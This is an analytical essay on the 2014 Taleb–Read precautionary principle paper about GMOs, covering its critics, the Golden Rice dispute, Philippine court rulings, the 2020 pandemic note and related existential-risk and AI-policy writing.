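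Taleb, Read and their co-authors are more convincing when they argue that a clean record cannot rule out ruin. Farmers have planted GM crops commercially for about 30 years. If the chance of ruin were *p* each year, the chance of getting through 30 years unharmed would be (1 − *p*)^30, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. The record alone therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above roughly one in ten. Nobody believes the risk is anywhere near that high, but that is because people know roughly what these plants are biologically and can find no way for them to cause global ruin.

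### Does evidence of harm matter?

Charles wrote that nobody had ever reported harm to human health from the process of genetic modification, and that there was no hypothesis to test in feeding trials on people. The authors gave him several hypotheses. Crops that tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate may carry more of it into food. Other crops produce Bt toxin, an insect-killing protein from a soil bacterium, inside their own cells. New proteins might be harmful, and inserted genes might disturb the regulation of other genes and lead to cancer.

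The authors also complained that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) neither tested GMOs nor required tests. Bailey says companies must submit safety results and satisfy the agency before it approves a crop. The authors' account was closer to the law as written, since consultation with the FDA was formally voluntary. But they did not mention the Environmental Protection Agency, which requires toxicity data on pesticides that plants produce, including Bt toxin.

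Taleb and colleagues cite five works as experimental evidence of risk. They rely most on Aris and Leblanc (2011), who found Bt toxin and traces of herbicides in the blood of women in Quebec. The regulator Food Standards Australia New Zealand objected that the test kit was not validated for human blood and that nobody had established whether the toxin came from GM food. Finding a substance in blood also doesn't show that it does harm. In two papers from 2013, Mesnage and colleagues exposed human cells in the laboratory to Bt toxins and to ingredients of glyphosate weedkillers. Mezzomo and colleagues (2013) gave mice spores and crystals of the Bt bacterium, not GM crops. López and colleagues (2012) reviewed the effects of pesticides used in South American GM farming.

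The worry about glyphosate has held up best. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as "probably carcinogenic", although American and European regulators concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. In late 2025 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, because of evidence that Monsanto employees had helped to write it. The retraction supports the distrust of industry science expressed by Taleb, Read and their co-authors.

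The argument that GM food is unsafe to eat has much weaker support. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from existing GM crops were less safe than other foods. It compared health trends in North America, where people had eaten GM foods since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people mostly had not. It found no differences in patterns of cancer, obesity, kidney disease or autism that it could attribute to GM food.

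Even if all five works had held up, they would have little to do with ruin. A commenter on Gelman's post asked how pesticide residues were relevant to ruin, unless their hidden effect was to make everybody sterile. Under the authors' own scheme, ordinary risk management would cover a weedkiller that gave some people cancer. David Ropeik called the paper advocacy "masquerading as ostensibly rational argument", in a tweet reproduced by Keith Kloor (2014) in *Why is Nassim Taleb So Venomous on Twitter?* The list of health scares gives his charge some support, because the authors believed that precaution needs no evidence of harm and so did not need the list for their argument.

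Taleb, Read and their co-authors do not need to show that GMOs have already done harm, but they do need to show that GMOs could do harm on a global scale, because their principle applies only to technologies that could.

### What a ban would cost

Charles cited a 2014 meta-analysis by Klümper and Qaim to dispute the paper's claim that GM crops increase pesticide use. The meta-analysis pooled 147 studies and found that, on average, GM crops had cut pesticide use by 37%, raised yields by 22% and raised farmers' profits by 68%. Taleb and his co-authors replied that total pesticide use is different from the amount that ends up in food. They said that herbicide-tolerant crops take more direct spraying and that Bt crops contain the pesticide. They added that weeds were evolving resistance, which would increase spraying again.

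Both sides are partly right, because the average combines insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant crops. Klümper and Qaim found larger pesticide savings and yield gains for the insect-resistant crops, and larger yield gains in developing countries than in rich ones. The 2016 National Academies report found that Bt crops had reduced insect damage and spraying, and that resistant weeds had become a serious problem. It found no evidence in national US data that genetic engineering had sped up long-run yield growth.

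Supporters of genetically modified crops point to Golden Rice. Researchers engineered it to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because a lack of the vitamin blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year and kills about half of them within a year of losing their sight. The biologist Craig Venter had cited it against GMO opponents before the paper appeared. GMWatch's *Expert who predicted global economic crash thinks risks from GMOs too great* (2013) records his telling them to "check your morals", and a reply from Taleb. Bailey argued at length on moral grounds that a ban would deny poor people known benefits to avoid a disaster that nobody can describe. He cited an estimate that a ten-year delay of Golden Rice had led to the loss of 1.4 million years of life in India alone.

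In the paper, Taleb and colleagues say that there are alternatives to Golden Rice, such as adding vitamins to food, and that hunger comes mainly from bad economic and agricultural policy. They calculate that the maize America turns into ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people. They also question the motives of the agribusinesses that promote the rice, and mention a trial conducted on Chinese children without adequate consent. Vegter answered that the patent holders had licensed the technology free for humanitarian use. He also argued, correctly, that governments could both end ethanol subsidies and grow Golden Rice.

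Some of the critics' numbers are too high. Bailey blames vitamin A deficiency for 1.9 to 2.8 million deaths a year, whereas Stevens and colleagues, in *The Lancet Global Health* (2015), estimated that it killed about 106,000 children in 2013. Activists and regulators also did not cause all of the delay to golden rice. The first version, in 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one followed only in 2005. The NESS (2019) attributed the 20-year wait partly to slow plant breeding and partly to precautionary rules, and did not think that Greenpeace had directly delayed development. The Philippines approved the rice for planting in 2021, but a court halted it in 2024. In June 2026 Bailey reported in *Reason* on a new calculation that Greenpeace was responsible for more than 100,000 child deaths. Any such figure depends heavily on how many families would have grown and eaten the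 rice.

If Golden Rice saved 100,000 lives a year, a generous assumption, that benefit would balance an annual extinction risk of one in 80,000 for the eight billion people alive today. Counting future generations would make the acceptable risk much lower. Bailey's moral argument therefore requires the true risk to be minute, while the paper's comparison with Russian roulette requires a larger one. Vegter rejected that comparison, writing that "there is no gun" and "there is no bullet". The benefits alone cannot settle the dispute, which depends on whether a crop could end the world.

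### Who is competent to judge?

Taleb, Read and their co-authors answer biologists with the carpenter fallacy, a comparison with roulette. In the podcast interview that Lusk discusses, Taleb ranked biologists lowest, statisticians above them and risk experts highest.

One of Gelman's commenters replied that anyone who wants to know whether a roulette wheel is fair must learn something about how it is made. An analyst can ignore a wheel's construction only if the wheel is ideal. Joseph Jagger, an English textile worker, is said to have won a fortune at Monte Carlo in the nineteenth century by finding a wheel whose defects favoured certain numbers. Similarly, the mathematics of ruin describes what happens if each exposure carries a probability *p* of disaster, but it cannot determine whether *p* is one in ten thousand or zero for a particular crop.

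The authors have a case against leaving everything to geneticists. Few geneticists are also trained in ecology, medicine and probability, and specialists failed to foresee the harm from thalidomide and Vioxx. The paper also cites a review of neuroscience articles in which 79 used a faulty method to compare two effects and 78 used the right one. This hardly justifies removing biologists from the panel, though it is a reason to add a statistician. The authors themselves rely on biological claims throughout, arguing that engineered genes spread, that selection weeds out harmful varieties, and that inserted genes disturb other genes. When Charles challenged these claims, they cited biologists.

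The dispute was often ugly. Kloor reports that Taleb responded to his interview request by asking whether he took money from GMO companies, and later asked followers to find out who financed Ropeik. In *Anti-GMO Statistician Nassim N. Taleb Responds to Criticism (Sort of)* (2014), emilskeptic says that Taleb called his critique "downright stupid" three minutes after somebody posted the link. The Genetic Literacy Project accused Taleb of calling Anne Glover, the EU's chief scientist, a "dangerous imbecile". The tweet that GMWatch reproduces tagged her account and said that there had always been many dangerous imbeciles in science. Violent Metaphors' *Good science communication means never calling them "retard"* (2015) criticised Taleb for insulting Kevin Folta, a plant scientist whose outreach work Monsanto had helped to fund, and for telling followers not to engage with "shills". Bailey says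 that Taleb agreed to debate him in the *Journal of Markets and Morality*, then withdrew without explanation after Bailey had filed his essay. On Taleb's side, Matthews, writing for GMWatch, quotes a GMO supporter threatening Joseph Norman with violence. On their project page, Taleb and colleagues allege that a group hired by the public relations firm Ketchum harassed secretaries at New York University as part of a smear campaign. Fortune (2015) confirms that the biotechnology industry had hired Ketchum, which posted questions to a website promoting GMOs, but that doesn't show that the firm was involved in the harassment.

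## How have courts and writers on existential risk used the paper?

In December 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court stopped field trials of a genetically modified eggplant, partly on precautionary grounds. The judges applied an older and broader principle than the one in the 2014 paper, and none of the 150 footnotes in the majority opinion cites the paper. Taleb and colleagues nevertheless link to the ruling on their project page as the court's "interpretation and application of our principle".

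### The eggplant case in the Philippines

The eggplant makes Bt toxin, which kills a caterpillar that bores into the fruit. The University of the Philippines Los Baños began testing it in open fields in 2010. In April 2012 Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of Filipino farmers and scientists, asked for a writ of kalikasan, an order that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Court of Appeals halted the trials on precautionary grounds in May 2013, about a year before the draft of the precautionary principle paper that Taleb's critics first answered.

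In *International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-Biotech Applications vs. Greenpeace Southeast Asia* (2015), the Supreme Court of the Philippines upheld that decision. It relied on its own 2010 rules for environmental cases, under which judges must apply the precautionary principle when it is not fully certain that an activity causes environmental harm. According to an annotation to the rules, the case for precaution is strongest where harm is uncertain, possibly irreversible and possibly serious. The majority found all three conditions in the eggplant case and wrote that genetic contamination would be "disastrous and irreversible" for a country so rich in species.

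This test leaves out the paper's requirement that the harm be systemic. Permanent damage to a single lake could meet the court's test, whereas Taleb and his co-authors would leave it to ordinary risk management. The judges also relied on evidence of harm, which the paper does not require, and found "a preponderance of evidence" that GMOs threatened Philippine ecosystems. Their remedy was milder than the paper's. They permanently banned the eggplant trials, which had already ended, but froze other GMO applications only until the government wrote new rules. The paper would require near-certain proof of safety, which better procedures cannot provide.

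The majority shared one source with the paper, the atlas *Transgene Escape*, which may explain some of the resemblance. Other sources were much weaker. The judges cited a web page that blamed the weedkiller Roundup for autism, and they gave a sympathetic account of Gilles-Éric Séralini's study of rats fed GM maize, which one journal had retracted and another had republished.

Lawyers disagreed about how much precaution had mattered to the result. Oscar Franklin Tan, a columnist, argued in the Inquirer's *SC Bt 'talong' decision* that the court had really struck down the government's GMO rules for their poor risk management and lack of openness. The majority faulted officials for neglecting public consultation and environmental assessment, but it called these failures "compelling reasons" for applying the precautionary principle. The judges therefore tied the officials' failures to precaution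 more closely than Tan does.

Justice Presbitero Velasco (2015), in his *Concurring Opinion*, thought the precautionary principle unnecessary. He called it a last resort and would have decided the case on the law of environmental impact statements. Justice Marvic Leonen (2015), in his own *Concurring Opinion*, thought the case was moot but the rules were void anyway, because they set no standard for judging applications and let applicants choose the community's representatives. As a possible standard, he suggested "reasonable certainty of no harm", a phrase from American food law. This standard resembles the burden of proof in the Taleb paper, but regulators routinely approve food additives under it. Neither Velasco's opinion nor the main text of Leonen's cites the paper.

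The link between the ruling and the paper seems to have come from commentators. On 14 December 2015 the trade news site AgroPages added to its account of the ruling, *Supreme Court of Philippines confirms GM eggplant ban*, that Taleb and others had explained the principle at length. According to Tan, the court had released only a press summary by then. In an essay on a "post-GMO ethic", Read wrote that the court had "in effect" adopted the authors' stance, but later in the essay he dropped "in effect". Read and Burnham wrote in *The Ecologist* that the court had "applied that test", meaning the avoidance of ruin.

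Another essay, *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, on Rupert Read's website, says an *Inquirer* article used the paper to defend the ruling. If so, the paper gave the ruling's supporters an argument afterwards, but it wasn't the court's reason for the decision.

In July 2016, less than eight months after the ruling, the Supreme Court of the Philippines granted nine motions for reconsideration and set its decision aside. It dismissed the case as moot because the trials had finished, the permits had expired, and the government had replaced the old rules. The judges said it had been "improper" to decide the merits and to void the rules "under the premises of the precautionary principle". They didn't reject the principle or declare the eggplant safe. The 2015 decision no longer has legal force, but Taleb and his co-authors don't mention the reversal beside their link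 to the decision.

### Golden Rice and the 2024 ruling

MASIPAG and Greenpeace went back to court in October 2022, after the government approved both Golden Rice and the eggplant for commercial planting. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, as Jane Bautista reported in the *Inquirer*. In August the court modified its decision but kept the ban on both crops, according to the *Inquirer*. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the rice locally, asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision.

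In December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban was still in force, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The following June, Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) mentioned Supreme Court rulings on Golden Rice and the eggplant but gave no dates or outcomes.

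The phrase "full scientific certainty" comes from the Rio Declaration, which rejects a lack of certainty as an excuse for delay. The Court of Appeals treated that lack of certainty as a reason for a ban. Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024), a republished commentary, attacked the decision. That criticism is predictable from this outlet, but the essay on Rupert Read's website makes a similar complaint about the Rio wording, arguing that "full scientific certainty" is too high a standard and makes precaution seem relevant to everything. Taleb, Read and their co-authors wrote their paper to replace that kind of rule, so the 2024 decision is closer to the naive principle they rejected than to their own.

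Philippine regulators have not treated GMOs as a single class of ruinous risk either. The Manila Bulletin reported that farmers were growing genetically engineered maize on 741,000 hectares by February 2025. In April 2026 the government approved another transgenic rice, enriched with iron and zinc. Under the paper's reasoning, both crops would need the same near-certain proof of safety as Golden Rice.

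Supporters of biotechnology are now trying to influence how judges think about precaution. In *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), ISAAA, the non-profit organisation that gave the 2015 eggplant case its name, describes two workshops for the judiciary. It held one with Bayer in 2025 and another in 2026 with CropLife, whose Philippine branch had intervened in the case. Participants in the first workshop called for a "calibrated, risk-based application" of the precautionary principle.

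### The coronavirus note of January 2020

On 26 January 2020, when the world had about 2,000 confirmed coronavirus cases, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taleb, who had co-written the 2014 paper, published a short note titled *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*. The note cites the 2014 paper, applies its principle directly to the outbreak, and restates its arguments about repeated exposure and against cost-benefit analysis.

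Norman and his co-authors also warned that early figures would make the virus look less dangerous than it was. Average infection rates would miss the few patients who infect many others, and death rates would lag because patients take time to die. Past epidemics were a poor guide because people now travel much more. They concluded that governments should restrict movement early, since failing to do so "will eventually cost everything", if not in this outbreak then in a later one.

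The 2014 paper put the burden of proof on people who wanted to introduce something new. No one proposes introducing a virus, so the note in effect put the burden on people who wanted to keep travel open. Applied this way, the principle requires action, which partly answers the complaint that Taleb and his co-authors ignored the dangers of doing nothing. The note also narrows their exemption for natural risks, because new viruses have appeared throughout history and only the amount of travel is new.

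Much of their advice can be justified without the infinite-harm argument. If cases double every five days, a government that waits 30 days has 64 times as many cases to contain. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis could therefore have favoured early travel restrictions, even for a virus that didn't threaten humanity's survival. The World Health Organization (WHO) later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population, which was a catastrophe but not ruin in the paper's sense.

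Officials did not take this view at first. Four days after the note appeared, the WHO's emergency committee declined to recommend any restrictions on travel or trade. In April, Bernard Avishai presented the note in *The New Yorker* as a warning governments had missed.

Scientists argued more about a follow-up study. In *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb examined 72 major epidemics from the past 2,500 years and found that the death tolls had such fat tails that the historical average was useless as a forecast. John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner objected in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that historians remember the worst outbreaks but not the thousands of smaller ones. They were right that such a list cannot show how often an outbreak becomes a disaster. But their objection does less to weaken the finding about fat tails, which depends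 mainly on the largest epidemics.

### Existential risk

Some of the paper's conclusions had appeared earlier in writing on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. A later author who makes the same point may therefore not have taken it from Taleb.

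Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) proposes a different remedy, which is to choose whatever gives humanity the best chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Applying this rule means comparing the probability of ruin with and without a technology, as critics wanted the 2014 paper to do. Bostrom also counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so a society that refused new technology forever might cause one.

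The philosopher Toby Ord makes an argument close to the repetition argument in *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, so Ord calls it unsustainable. Like Taleb and his co-authors, he thinks natural risks are far smaller than those people create, and he estimates them at about one in 10,000 per century. But he relies heavily on how long humans and similar species have survived, rather than on the record of life as a whole. He wants to lower the total risk and keep it low, which may require some new technologies.

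David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) is closer to the paper's argument about connected systems. Manheim suggests that growing complexity may make civilisation so fragile that it collapses without any single dangerous invention. If he is right, officials could vet every new technology separately and still miss the danger.

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the value that many of these writers place on preventing extinction. He was not writing about the Taleb paper, but his calculation in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) creates a problem for it. Suppose that each century of human life has value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

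*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The expected future is worth only five centuries if *r* is one in six, and 99 if *r* is one in a hundred. The paper's repetition argument also assumes a constant risk to show that ruin is certain in the long run. But under that assumption, the future that ruin would destroy has a finite expected value, so the expected harm is finite too. The two arguments can both hold if the risk falls slowly over time, but the paper's formula keeps it constant.

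### Artificial intelligence and the authors' later work

Some recent proposals about AI resemble the paper's but don't rely on its mathematics. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, invokes the precautionary principle by name. It proposes building AI that explains the world but doesn't pursue goals in it, much as Taleb and his co-authors want dangerous technologies redesigned so that they can no longer cause ruin. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Such a ban would put the burden of proof on developers, as the 2014 paper does.

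Read would probably ask for more than a broad consensus. In his essay on GMOs, he writes that an 80% consensus that a plane is safe would be "entirely insufficient" for letting it fly, while a 20% consensus that people are changing the climate would be plenty to worry about. AI would easily fail the standard he sets for planes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, found that between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

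Rupert Read does not draw that conclusion himself. The essay on his website mentions AI only while attacking the "proactionary principle", the view that humanity should court risk as it moves into an age of AI and transhumanism (the use of technology to go beyond human biological limits). It says that people who keep taking such risks make ruin "a racing certainty". It also objects to the name, because precaution can be proactive, for example when it leads to new research or the adoption of safer technology. But it doesn't explain how AI could cause ruin or why the harm would be irreversible, as the 2014 paper's test would require.

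In December 2015 Taleb and colleagues added an extension of the paper to their project page, a note on transgenic organisms and computational complexity, which is the study of how fast problems become harder as they grow. They claim that moving genes between species makes the problem harder by a whole complexity class. At most, that would show that nobody can check every combination of genes, not that any combination could destroy an ecosystem. The page also lists a short statement on climate models but nothing on AI, so Read's remarks on AI can't be attributed to his co-authors.
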